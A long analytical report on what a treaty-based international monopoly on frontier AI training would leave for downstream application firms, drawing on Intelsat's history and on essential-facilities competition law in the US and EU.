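# Application businesses built on a joint international project's monopoly AI model

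## What a joint project would leave for outside firms to do

Several proposals for governing advanced AI would have a group of governments sponsor one body, here called the project, to train the most capable models, and would stop everyone else from training rival models. The project would be a monopolist, the only seller of something that many other businesses need. No government has set one up, but the proposals are detailed enough, with one including draft treaty articles, to examine what they would leave for private firms to do.

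The question matters most to downstream firms, which buy the use of a model from whoever trained it and sell something built on top, such as a coding assistant, a legal research tool or an agent that handles customers' complaints. Today such a firm can choose among several suppliers of frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models available, and can threaten to leave if its supplier raises the price. A buyer's outside option is whatever it can turn to when its supplier refuses to sell or overcharges. A monopoly on frontier training takes away the best outside option, leaving the firm to use older models, train smaller ones itself, or go without.

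### Where the monopoly would sit, and four ways to sell a model

The AI industry has four layers. Chip makers supply the processors, data-centre operators house and power them, developers use them to train models, and application companies turn the models into products. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, and anyone with a copy of them can run and alter the model. The project would occupy the developer layer. It would depend on control of the chip layer, which is feasible because so few companies make advanced chips. Many steps of the supply chain have only one to three companies, according to Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

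How much business remains at the fourth layer depends on the form in which the third layer sells.

| Form of access | What the buyer can do | What the seller can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| API access: the buyer sends requests over a network to the seller's machines and usually pays by the token, a unit of text of roughly a short word | Write instructions, attach documents and software tools, build any product that the terms of use allow | Everything, at once: the account, the speed, the permitted uses, the model version |
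| Hosted fine-tuning: the seller trains the model further on the buyer's examples and keeps the weights | Adapt the model to a task or a house style | The tuned model along with the original; the buyer is left with its examples |
| Dedicated installation: the seller places a sealed copy on machines reserved for one customer | Keep data in-house, count on fixed capacity, stay on one version | Updates and support, and the copy itself if it needs the seller's periodic authorisation to run |
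| Released weights: the buyer receives the file | Run the model anywhere and alter it without asking | Later versions; a file already delivered is beyond recall, though a court may enforce its licence |

A company that uses the model through an API needs no chips of its own and can start in an afternoon, but it loses the model as soon as it is refused access. A company with released weights cannot be cut off this way, but it has to find machines to run the model on, so the weights of a large model are worth little in a country that cannot import good chips.

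### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

The most concrete design is in the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published in January 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a worldwide satellite network, and appends a draft treaty in plain English. The treaty defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as a system that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). MacAskill presents the design as work in progress and expects many details to be wrong.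 In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he adds that he has become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable at all. The draft is therefore much weaker evidence of what governments would sign than of what a sympathetic designer thought to include.

Member countries would agree to train models above 10^27 FLOP only with the organisation's approval. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and the total used in training is the usual measure of a model's scale. Belfield explains that regulators favour it as a trigger because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak of one Nvidia H100, would need about 32,000 years to reach 10^27, and a hundred thousand such chips would need about four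 months. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, a fiftieth of the threshold, and a run of 2 × 10^29 was possible by 2030. Steady exponential growth from GPT-4's release in 2023 to that figure would take the largest runs past 10^27 in about 2026, which puts the threshold somewhere near the present frontier. A downstream firm could therefore lawfully train its own mid-sized models. However, the organisation could move the threshold as algorithms become more efficient, and the same efficiency would make smaller models good substitutes for the project's.

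MacAskill writes in his summary that members would ban all frontier training outside the project, but the treaty text allows exceptions. A firm could get approval for a training run above the computing threshold if it accepted oversight to verify that its model does not gain the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. It is unclear how this would apply to fine-tuning. If the computing power used to train the original model counts towards the total, every fine-tuned version of a large project model would exceed the threshold and need approval.

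Forethought's draft treaty gives outside firms no right to use the models. Member countries get a share of profit, influence over decisions and the ability to buy frontier chips. Companies and individuals may buy equity, which brings a proportional share of profit but no votes, and only companies worth more than $1 trillion are invited to join as members. The draft offers API access to countries rather than firms. Non-member countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not attempted unapproved runs above the threshold or attacked a member, may purchase access to "models that Intelsat for AGI have chosen to make open-access". Member countries receive all the benefits offered to these non-members. MacAskill's explanatory table describes this access as "cheap restricted API access", but the treaty clause sets no price and doesn't say that it will be cheap. The draft also contains no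 duty to treat customers alike, no notice period before a withdrawal and no appeal. If a country loses its standing, its firms lose both the model and much of their foreign market, since the other countries would cut it out of all AI-related trade.

The organisation would own the models, and shareholders would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, the other eight founders 15% between them and countries in good standing 10%, with the remaining 23% for sale in stages to later members and to companies. Shareholders would need two-thirds of the votes to deploy a model, release its weights, transfer commercial rights to a private company, choose the development laboratory, or rule on a country's standing. All other decisions would need a simple majority. Prices, usage limits, fine-tuning rights and the selection of customers are not among the decisions that require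 two-thirds, so the United States could apparently settle them alone.

Even the two-thirds rule might let the United States decide alone. If companies bought the entire 23%, which carries no votes when they hold it, and only voting shares count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 parts, or 67.5%. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founding members, but the treaty text omits this condition. Under the treaty text, a software firm in Seoul or Toronto that wanted the weights released would have to persuade the US government and perhaps no one else.

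The security provisions further limit how outside firms could access the models. The draft defines a secure model partly as one that nobody can realistically alter into an unsafe one. MacAskill would also like to encrypt the weights and divide them among the founding countries, two-thirds of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Under those terms, the most capable models probably could not leave the organisation's data centres, either as released weights or as sealed copies in a customer's building, and the organisation would have to screen any fine-tuning it hosted. Firms would therefore likely use the best models through an API, though the organisation might release the weights of old ones. The data centres would also have kill switches accessible to the leaders of every founding country. MacAskill intends these to protect against an American seizure of the project,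 but they could also interrupt service to a firm that runs hospital records on the model, over a dispute unrelated to the firm.

### The Pre-Training Project and a private alternative

An older design starts from the worry that whoever ran a single project would have too much power. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that merging Western development into one project would probably do more harm than good, though they were very unsure. If it happened anyway, they wanted the design to include market mechanisms, such as letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell API access. In the forum discussion that followed the paper's publication that December, a commenter developed this idea into a named division of labour.

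A "Pre-Training Project" would be limited to pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from vast quantities of data, and to assessing the resulting model for globally catastrophic risks. It would do further training only where those two jobs required it, including to make AI agents for its own research. More than five companies would then fine-tune the models, build them into products, sell API access, and check the safety of particular uses. They would also write the scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks.

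The commenter expected that the project could not steer the technology to its own advantage, spend its profits on lobbying or charge monopoly prices, and that competition among the companies would pass the gains on to the public. Strict limits and close monitoring might well secure the first two, though the commenter granted that whether they would hold needs more work. The claim about prices does not follow, because a monopolist that sells only to half a dozen wholesalers can still charge them as much as the final customers will bear. Competition among the wholesalers then leaves each of them with little of the margin. Barring the project from retail removes its motive to favour its own products over a rival's, but holding down the wholesale price takes a separate rule, such as the restriction on the project's right to make money that Forethought's post also suggests.

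Another participant in the same discussion was sceptical on this point, arguing that competition among developers now keeps prices close to the cost of running the models, and that a lone project with a big lead could charge far more. A co-author of the post agreed and added that the project could sell weaker models at a large mark-up and keep the strongest for itself to extend its lead.

In the conclusion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson sum up their plan in one sentence, which would require the project to share only models near the state of the art. An appendix on how to stop a leading developer from dominating the rest gives buyers some idea of how near. It floats two rules: the leader would have to provide cheap API access to models close to its best, and it would have to sell other developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective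 FLOP of its best one. "Effective" means that better algorithms are counted as extra computing power. Belfield's figures imply that computing power grows a little under fourfold a year, so a tenfold gap in raw computing power is about 21 months. Improving algorithms would shorten the delay. If the project had the same obligations to downstream firms, they would always have a model one or two years old that nobody could take back.

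But all such provisions would depend on policy, which a government can reverse. Forethought's post concedes that market mechanisms inside a monopoly would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival". The competing companies would also all rely on the project's model, so an application business could switch between them over price or service and still lose its product if the project withdrew the model.

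Both designs end private frontier training as an independent business, whereas Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would keep it. In his model, one or several corporations develop AGI, investors anywhere in the world can buy shares, and the host government regulates. The corporation decides what to develop, whom to sell to and at what price. With several corporations, a downstream firm's position stays roughly as it is now. With only one, the firm faces a private monopolist that may enter any application market, and Bostrom allows that the US government might shield that monopolist from antitrust action, which an excluded firm would otherwise turn to. He names private investment as a key difference between his model and an Intelsat for AGI, but MacAskill's later draft narrows that difference by letting companies buy equity. Owning a stake in the monopolist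 does not replace being able to buy from it, but it might work as a hedge against high access prices, since the monopolist's profits would tend to rise with them.

### Contractor, reseller or product builder

A firm that is no longer allowed to train its own frontier models could still work for the project as a contractor. Forethought's proposal mentions Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. The contractor's researchers would stay at the frontier and somebody else would pay for the training, but the project would own the result. Firms might also be forced into this role. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a national project under the US government, which might use the Defense Production Act to compel companies to accept contracts and to control the distribution of essential supplies. This could in effect ban frontier training outside the project.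 The obvious contractors also sell applications, and knowing months ahead what the next model can do would give them an advantage over every other downstream firm. If a contractor were also voted the commercial rights to the model, it would become its competitors' supplier.

A reseller or fine-tuner buys access to the model in bulk, adapts it to an industry or a language, and sells access to other businesses. The Pre-Training Project would create several places for such firms, but its proposer left open who would fill them. MacAskill's draft does not guarantee any. The business is risky because the wholesale price is likely to be a large part of the firm's costs, and a better general model from the project can make last year's adaptation worthless.

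Product builders buy access from the project or a reseller and earn their money on things the model does not contain, such as the software around it, their customers' records, knowledge of a trade and a sales force. They need the least from the supplier, but they have the most competitors because newcomers can buy the same access. Their need for the newest model varies widely. A firm that sorts invoices can probably use a two-year-old model, but a firm selling an autonomous programmer probably needs the latest one, because customers will compare its product with what the newest model can do.

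No joint project has ever sold a model, so evidence on how firms building on one would fare has to come from elsewhere: an international satellite monopoly, the law on bottlenecks that competitors cannot do without, two national telephone networks that regulators opened to rivals, and AI companies that ran into trouble over the price or supply of models in 2025 and 2026. These cases look very different, so it helps to ask the same four questions of each. Who controlled the input? On what terms could others get it, including what the owner could withdraw and how fast? How much did it cost, both in absolute terms and relative to what the dependent firms could charge their customers? Did those firms survive as independent businesses, or only by building their own input or selling themselves to a company that had it?

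## How Intelsat, an international monopoly, sold satellite capacity

Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, is probably the closest commercial precedent for the proposed project. Governments founded it in 1964, and it became a private company in 2001. It sold capacity for telephone calls, telex and television, and for about two decades it ran the only worldwide commercial satellite system. Its monopoly was weaker than the project's would be. Undersea cables always carried some of the same traffic, and members only had to consult Intelsat before backing a rival, whereas the project's members would have to forbid rivals.

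### Owners who were also the customers

The US Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) in 1962 as a private company under government regulation. The same law committed the United States to a satellite system that would serve all nations without discrimination (Rein and Frank, *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*). Eleven countries signed interim agreements in August 1964. Comsat started with 61% of the ownership and votes, and it also managed the system. The other members accepted this on the understanding that they would renegotiate, and they got much better terms in the definitive agreements, which took effect in February 1973. Forethought's draft treaty copies this two-stage design, with definitive terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045.

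Each member state, called a Party, either invested in Intelsat itself or designated a telecommunications body, called the signatory, to do so. In most countries the signatory was the state telephone monopoly, and in the United States it was Comsat. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) set each signatory's investment share equal to its share of all signatories' use of the system, subject to a small minimum. As other countries' traffic grew, Comsat's stake shrank to about 20% by 2000.

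Tying ownership to use largely protected the signatories from monopoly pricing. Suppose a signatory accounts for a share *s* of both use and ownership, Intelsat collects *P* in charges, and the system costs *C* to run. The signatory pays *sP* and gets back *s(P − C)* in profit, so its net cost is *sC* whatever Intelsat charges. A customer that used the same capacity but owned nothing would pay *sP*. In Forethought's design, companies' equity would not depend on how much they use the AI model.

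No governor on Intelsat's board could cast more than 40% of the votes. A substantive decision needed the support of either four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors. The United States therefore couldn't set commercial terms alone, whereas its fixed 52% share of the proposed project would apparently let it do so.

### The rule of uniform charges

Article V(d) of the Agreement required Intelsat's rate for each type of use to be "the same for all applicants". The rule also covered users in non-member countries. A telephone circuit to a small Pacific island cost the same as one across the North Atlantic, although the busy North Atlantic route was much cheaper to serve per call. Uniform charges kept remote countries connected but made the busy routes attractive to rivals that could choose their customers.

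The rule limited discrimination, but it did not limit the general level of charges, which the board set, or guarantee that capacity would be available. It also did not cover what signatories such as Comsat or a foreign telephone monopoly charged their own customers, because domestic law governed those charges. A user that was not a signatory could complain to the board, which could pass the complaint to the Meeting of Signatories. The Meeting could "consider and express its views", but its members were the companies whose mark-ups the user was most likely to be complaining about.

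### Why the FCC kept Comsat out of retail

In spring 1965 news agencies, a newspaper, a television network and an airline asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American regulator, how they could buy circuits from Comsat without going through a telephone or telegraph company. The FCC (1966) held in its "authorized user" opinion that the law allowed such sales, but it would authorise them only in exceptional cases. One was the service Comsat had tailored for NASA's Apollo programme, and another would be a carrier refusing a reasonable request. Otherwise Comsat was to be a carrier's carrier, selling wholesale to companies that served the public.

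The FCC's reasons would apply just as well to a monopoly seller of AI models. The carriers could not get licences to run international satellites, so they depended on Comsat, which wanted to sell directly only to customers large enough to lease whole circuits. In 1965 the international telegraph and telex companies, known as record carriers, had net operating revenues of $20.3 million before income tax. Leased circuits brought in $20.2 million at little variable cost, so losing them could have eliminated nearly all the profit. Comsat also seemed to intend to charge carriers and final customers about the same price. That would have left carriers no margin to cover their own costs, which competition lawyers call a margin squeeze. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, had put the record carriers in this position with its Atlantic cables around 1960. The FCC responded in 1964 by excluding AT&T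 from future leases of international circuits that combined voice and data.

The carriers protected by this barrier earned high returns. *FCC Needs To Monitor A Changing International Telecommunications Market* (1983), by GAO, Congress's auditor, cites an FCC audit of the record carriers' returns on telex. The most profitable carrier earned between 34% and 58%, and the least profitable between 19% and 25%. The FCC opened a review of Comsat's wholesale charges in 1965 but did not finish it until 1978, when it found that Comsat's earnings were excessive. It ordered substantial cuts, but the public did not immediately benefit because the carriers between Comsat and the public could keep the savings.

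In 1982 the FCC let Comsat sell to anyone, provided it separated its regulated satellite business from its competitive ventures. After a court challenge, the FCC reissued the policy in 1985. By then it had also let the carriers enter one another's markets. MCI, a long-distance telephone company, bought two of the record carriers during the 1980s.

### Article XIV(d) and PanAmSat

Under Article XIV(d) of the Agreement, a member or signatory had to consult the Assembly of Parties before it, or anyone in a member's territory, used separate satellites for international public telecommunications. The consultation was meant to ensure technical compatibility and "to avoid significant economic harm to the global system". Every state had one vote in the Assembly, which had six months to reply and could only make recommendations. Domestic systems needed only a technical consultation, and satellites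 used solely for national security were exempt.

A government could in principle ignore an unfavourable recommendation, but an international link needed a partner in the other country. That partner was usually a state telephone monopoly that also owned part of Intelsat. GAO found that these monopolies were typically uninterested in American efforts to foster competition, or even opposed to them.

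René Anselmo, a Spanish-language television executive, founded Pan American Satellite, or PanAmSat, in 1984. That November President Reagan determined that international satellite systems separate from Intelsat were required in the national interest, which allowed the FCC to license them. The government barred new systems from connecting to the public telephone network and required at least one foreign government to join the United States in consulting Intelsat. PanAmSat found a partner in Peru, the consultation ended in 1987, and the company's first satellite was launched in June 1988. To serve more countries, PanAmSat had to find more partners and go through consultation again.

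The ban on telephone connections was probably the heavier burden. According to GAO, voice carriers took 77% of American overseas communications revenue in 1981, so the ban left PanAmSat to compete only for television and private business networks. The US government and Intelsat relaxed the limits in steps during the 1990s and had removed them by 1997. The FCC (1996) also allowed all US-licensed satellite systems to offer both domestic and international service.

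PanAmSat survived, and Intelsat bought it in 2006 for about $3.2 billion. But PanAmSat is a poor example for an application business, because it avoided depending on Intelsat by launching its own satellites, which is the equivalent of training a frontier model without the project's approval.

### Rival satellites or undersea fibre?

Intelsat's charges fell steeply even before it had private competitors in orbit. The annual price of a telephone half-circuit, meaning one country's half of a link through the satellite, dropped from about $32,000 in 1965 to under $5,000 in the mid-1980s. Better technology explains much of the fall. Early Bird, Intelsat's first satellite, could carry 240 telephone circuits, while each Intelsat V satellite of the 1980s could carry about 12,000. Intelsat also faced competition from cables throughout, and its owners had little to gain from high prices because they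 were also its customers.

Intelsat then faced two new kinds of competition. PanAmSat's satellite launched in June 1988, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable, TAT-8, opened that December with room for about 40,000 calls. It is hard to separate their effects using prices from the 1990s, but the regulator's findings on where Comsat still had market power give some indication.

The FCC's *Commission Declares Comsat Non-Dominant in Competitive Markets* (1998) found that Comsat was no longer dominant in markets that supplied about 85% of its Intelsat revenue; the FCC (1999) later put the figure at 92%. In full-time television transmission, Comsat had lost its dominance everywhere, probably mainly because of rival satellites, since a satellite could deliver a channel to many places at once and a cable of that period could not. For switched telephone calls and private lines, Comsat remained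 dominant on routes to 63 countries and territories. Many were landlocked countries, such as Chad, Mali and Zambia, which undersea fibre could not reach directly, or remote islands, such as Nauru and Saint Helena, which it was slow to reach. This suggests that fibre did more than rival satellites to break the monopoly in telephony, although the rivals had been free to carry ordinary calls for little more than a year. Rival satellites had not opened every television market, as Comsat was still dominant in 142 countries for occasional video, the short bookings that broadcasters make for news and sport.

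The FCC tentatively concluded that any new price regulation on the captive routes should give customers there the benefit of the rates charged on competitive routes. A regulator could not do this for a project with a monopoly everywhere, because there would be no competitive price to copy. The nearest equivalent to competition from fibre would be the smaller models that firms could still lawfully train.

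### Direct access and Comsat's mark-up

In 1992 Intelsat began selling to customers other than its signatories. Level 3 access let a customer contract for capacity at the rate signatories paid. Level 4 customers also invested in proportion to their use, which gave them an owner's protection against overcharging. But Intelsat sold directly only where the national signatory agreed. According to the FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1998), 76 countries allowed Level 3 and another 18 allowed Level 4, while Comsat, the US signatory, had authorised neither. The FCC had rejected direct access in 1984 because it expected end users to save little.

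The FCC's *Direct Access to the INTELSAT System* (1999) found that customers could save between 10% and 71% of Comsat's rates by buying directly from Intelsat. Intelsat therefore charged between $29 and $90 for a service that Comsat sold at $100. The FCC allowed customers to buy directly, an arrangement called Level 3 access, and let Comsat collect a 5.58% surcharge for its expenses as signatory. If the savings exclude the surcharge, as the order's wording suggests, a direct customer would have paid about $31 to $95. Comsat would also continue to earn a return, then 14–18%, on the capital that funded the capacity direct customers used. It had been collecting its mark-up on top of that return. The FCC refused carriers' requests to reopen their long-term contracts with Comsat.

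Congress put direct access into law with the Open-Market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act, of March 2000. The Act protected existing contracts, and it told the FCC to check whether customers had enough opportunity to buy directly. In FCC's *Availability of INTELSAT Space Segment Capacity to Users and Service Providers* (2000), the answer was no. The regulator measured capacity in transponder units, each a fixed slice of radio bandwidth:

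| Capacity accessible from the United States, 2000 | Transponder units | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted or reserved by Comsat | 153 | about 59% |
| Held by direct-access customers | 10 | about 4% |
| Uncommitted | 64 | about 25% |
| Total, including other holders | 257 | 100% |

Much of the uncommitted capacity was in scattered fragments too small to be useful. Comsat could renew its long leases without limit, and when another customer asked for capacity on which Comsat had first refusal, Comsat could convert its claim into a firm reservation. Sprint and WorldCom, two large American carriers, reported that of the 172 direct orders Intelsat had processed, it had filled only 26, refusing 72 for lack of capacity and 74 because no foreign carrier had agreed to take the matching half of the circuit. Comsat replied that WorldCom had knowingly ordered frequencies that were already taken, to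 make direct access look worse than it was. The FCC did not need to decide whether Comsat was hoarding capacity. It told the parties to negotiate in good faith and left open stronger measures.

An AI project could have the same problem with computing power. If contractors and early customers had reserved most of its machines for years ahead, a newcomer entitled to the published price might still wait months for usable capacity.

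### What survived privatisation

The ORBIT Act used access to the American market to push Intelsat towards privatisation. Until Intelsat met the Act's criteria, the FCC could not authorise it to provide certain additional services, as the agency explained to Congress in 2003. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and the signatories became shareholders. Intelsat absorbed its main American distributor, Comsat, the following year, when the FCC's *Order and Authorization* (2002) approved the assignment of Comsat's licences to Intelsat.

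A small treaty body, ITSO, still supervises the company's remaining public duties, including non-discriminatory access and service to countries that depended on its satellites. These duties are difficult for ITSO to enforce because it no longer owns the satellite system. The company also uses orbital positions and radio frequencies that the member states regard as their common heritage. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) records the loss of several such positions in recent years. The government that had registered one of them asked to cancel it four days before a treaty amendment to strengthen the positions' protection took effect.

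### Could a shut-out firm sue?

In 1989 PanAmSat's parent, Alpha Lyracom, brought an antitrust case against Comsat, alleging among other things that Comsat had worked with Intelsat's other signatories to keep PanAmSat out of the market. In *Alpha Lyracom v. Comsat* (1991), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit held that Comsat was immune from antitrust liability for what it did as a signatory, but not for what it did as an ordinary carrier. The immunity covered decisions made inside Intelsat, which were the most likely to exclude a rival. PanAmSat could pursue only its claims about Comsat's conduct as a carrier. Comsat won on those too, and the appeals court upheld the result in 1997.

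Intelsat had immunity of its own. When the FCC allowed direct access in 1999, it said it would expect Intelsat to waive that immunity voluntarily when marketing services directly or negotiating special deals with American carriers. Congress went further in the ORBIT Act and removed Comsat's immunity, except for actions the US government had specifically instructed Comsat in writing to take.

American courts have since narrowed the immunity of international organisations in general. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), Indian farmers and fishermen sued the World Bank's private-lending arm over a coal-fired power plant it had helped finance. The Supreme Court ruled that the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives such bodies the same immunity foreign governments have today. Foreign governments can generally be sued over commercial activity with a sufficient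 connection to the United States. The plaintiffs still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was essentially about conduct in India.

A company that the project cut off from its models could therefore argue in an American court that the project was not immune from suit. Selling API access looks commercial, and half of the data centres in Forethought's design would be in the United States. The project would probably reply that it had withdrawn access for security reasons, as a government might, or that member states abroad had made the decision. Even if the court rejected the project's claim to immunity, the company would have to show that some law obliged the project to deal with it.

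The treaty could also bar lawsuits altogether. The Supreme Court noted in *Jam* that the 1945 Act only sets a default, and that an organisation's founding treaty can grant more immunity. In Europe, the European Court of Human Rights held in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999) that a court deciding whether to respect an organisation's immunity should consider whether the claimant has another reasonable way to protect its rights. Arbitration might satisfy that test, but ordinary customers had no right to use Intelsat's arbitration system, which was for members, signatories and the organisation itself.

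A downstream firm would need more protection than Intelsat's rule of uniform charges. The project's treaty would have to reserve some capacity for new customers, require notice before the project withdraws access, and let companies bring claims themselves, either in arbitration or in a court where the project had waived its immunity. Intelsat gave its signatories one such protection. A signatory in breach had three months after formal notice to fix the breach before the board could suspend its rights, unless the breach was an unpaid capital contribution. The treaty gave Intelsat's other customers no equivalent. Companies would do best to press for these terms before governments sign, since a later amendment would need the consent of members that profit from the existing terms.

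## When competition law makes a monopolist deal with rivals

A downstream firm that failed to get access terms into the project's treaty would have to rely on general competition law. Even a monopolist may generally choose its customers. Courts have made an exception for essential facilities, which are inputs that rivals need, cannot reasonably duplicate and can get only from a monopolist. The US Supreme Court has nearly eliminated this exception, while the EU's Court of Justice widened its own version in 2025.

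### From railway bridges to telephone wires

In the early twentieth century, a railroad could not enter St. Louis without using the bridges, ferry or yards of a single association. The companies that ran the fourteen railroad systems serving the city held all the association's shares, according to the Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis' *Appellees' Statement and Brief* (1911). In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the combination illegally restrained interstate commerce. The government wanted a break-up, but the Court instead ordered the owners to give other railroads access on fair terms. The Court left the parties to work out those terms, under threat of a break-up if they failed, as Guggenberger (2021) recounts in *The Essential Facilities Doctrine in the Digital Economy*.

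No court relied on the essential-facilities doctrine by name until 1977, in a dispute over a football stadium in Washington. The usual test comes from *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co.* (1983), decided by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. MCI carried long-distance traffic on its own network but needed AT&T's local wires to reach its customers, and AT&T refused to connect it. The court required four things:

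1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist denies the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI won $1.8 billion at trial, after the automatic tripling of antitrust damages. The appeals court agreed that AT&T had broken the law by refusing to connect MCI, but it ordered a new trial on damages, in which MCI won about $113 million. The same court later held that the fourth element covers every legitimate business reason for a refusal.

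The U.S. Supreme Court went furthest in protecting an excluded rival in *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp.* (1985). Three companies with ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, had introduced a joint six-day ticket in 1962. One of them, Ski Co., came to own three of the resort's four mountains. For the 1978–79 season it offered Highlands, which owned the fourth, a fixed 12.5% of the ticket's revenue, well below Highlands' historical share. When Highlands refused, Ski Co. ended the joint ticket. It would not sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price, and it refused vouchers backed by money in a local bank. Highlands' market share fell from 20.5% in 1976–77 to 11% in 1980–81. The Court upheld an award of $7.5 million without relying on the essential-facilities doctrine. It reasoned that the jury could have concluded Ski Co. gave up sales to harm a smaller competitor.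 Ski Co. took over Highlands' operations in 1993.

The U.S. Supreme Court retreated in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required Verizon, formerly the local telephone monopoly in New York, to share its network with competitors. In late 1999 the competitors complained that Verizon was not filling many of their orders. Regulators investigated, and Verizon had to pay $3 million to the U.S. Treasury and $10 million to the competitors. A law firm that bought telephone service from one of those competitors then sued Verizon under antitrust law.

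The Court held that the law firm had no antitrust claim. In *Aspen*, Ski Co. had ended a voluntary, and so presumably profitable, arrangement and had refused to sell a rival something it already sold to the public. Verizon had shared its network only because a statute required it to, and it did not otherwise sell the parts its competitors wanted. The Court placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability. It said it had never recognised the essential-facilities doctrine and did not need to accept or reject it here, because the doctrine serves no purpose where access exists. Quoting the leading antitrust treatise, it said such claims should fail where an agency has "effective power to compel sharing and to regulate its scope and terms".

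If the project's treaty gave downstream firms a right of access and a regulator to enforce it, an American court would probably reject any essential-facilities claim, and the firms would depend entirely on the regulator. A weak regulator might not defeat the claim, because the treatise's rule requires the regulator's power to be effective. Intelsat's Meeting of Signatories, which could only express views on a customer's complaint, would hardly qualify. Forethought's draft has neither an access right for firms nor a regulator, so firms could at least still make the claim.

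### Newspapers, servers and car screens

EU law forbids a company to abuse a dominant position. The strict test for when refusing access is an abuse comes from *Bronner* (1998). Oscar Bronner published *Der Standard*, which had less than 4% of Austria's daily newspaper circulation. Mediaprint, whose papers had nearly half, ran the country's only nationwide home-delivery network, and Bronner wanted to pay it to deliver his paper too. The Court of Justice said that a refusal would be an abuse only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access, had no objective justification, and concerned a service that was indispensable to that firm, with no actual or potential substitute.

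*Der Standard* could use the post, shops and kiosks, and it is still in business, which suggests that the Court was right about these substitutes. To prove that Mediaprint's delivery network was indispensable, Bronner also had to show that a second network would not be viable even for a publisher with Mediaprint's circulation. It was not enough that his own paper was too small to support one.

The EU courts relaxed the test in *Microsoft* (2007). Sun Microsystems had asked Microsoft for the technical information that Sun's server software needed to work properly with Windows. The court accepted that Microsoft's refusal was abusive because it threatened effective competition, even though some rivals survived in parts of the market. It did not require proof that the refusal had blocked a particular new product, because showing that it held back technical development was enough. Sun had already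 settled with Microsoft for nearly $2 billion by the time of the ruling.

The largest change is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), known as *Android Auto*. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched JuicePass, an app for finding and booking electric-car charging stations. Enel asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which puts phone apps on a car's built-in screen. Google refused, saying at first that it had no software template for such apps and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google €102 million. Enel would probably have lost under *Bronner*, because JuicePass worked on phones without Android Auto.

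The Court held that *Bronner*'s indispensability condition does not apply to a platform that its owner developed intending other companies to use it. Refusing a rival access to such a platform can be abusive if access would make the rival's product more attractive to consumers and the refusal is capable of harming competition. The rival does not have to be failing. The owner may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise, the owner must do the development work needed for access within a reasonable time, and may charge an appropriate fee.

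Italy's highest administrative court largely upheld the authority's decision in October 2025 but ordered it to recalculate the fine, as Conventus Law reports in *The Administrative Court of Appeal Has Confirmed the AGCM's Decision*. JuicePass had been shut out from the start of 2020 until early 2021, when sales of electric cars were growing fast. Enel therefore waited more than four years after the exclusion ended for a final ruling that it was unlawful.

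The reach of *Android Auto* is disputed. Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the European Commission's legal service, calls the more dramatic predictions overblown in *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a set of slides giving his personal views. He argues that *Bronner* was always the exception, and that its application depends on whom the owner had in view when it decided to develop the platform. An API for selling a model to other companies seems to have been developed with outside users in view. *Bronner* would probably still govern a model that a developer trains for its own research and never sells. If the project kept its best model for itself, firms that wanted access would therefore face the stricter *Bronner* test.

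European and American law also differ on how a regulator's existing access requirement affects a competition claim. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the Court of Justice held that the *Bronner* conditions did not apply to a telephone company that already had a legal duty to share its network. An access clause in the project's treaty would therefore probably strengthen a downstream firm's claim under European law but weaken it under American law.

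### What counts as a fair and reasonable price

A right of access does little for a rival if the owner can set any price, so courts and regulators usually require terms that are fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND). FRAND has no formula for the price. In practice the owner names a price, the buyer objects, and a tribunal works out what the input would have cost if the owner could not withhold it.

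In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to license its server information on reasonable terms. Microsoft asked for 2.98% of a licensee's product revenue for the information and 3.87% for a patent licence. The Commission objected that the price should reflect how innovative the technology was and what comparable technology cost, and should exclude any value that came only from being able to work with Windows. It judged 166 of the 173 technologies not innovative. In October 2007 Microsoft cut its price to a single payment of €10,000 for the information, with an optional patent licence at 0.4% of revenue. The Commission fined Microsoft €899 million for having overcharged until then, which a court later reduced to €860 million.

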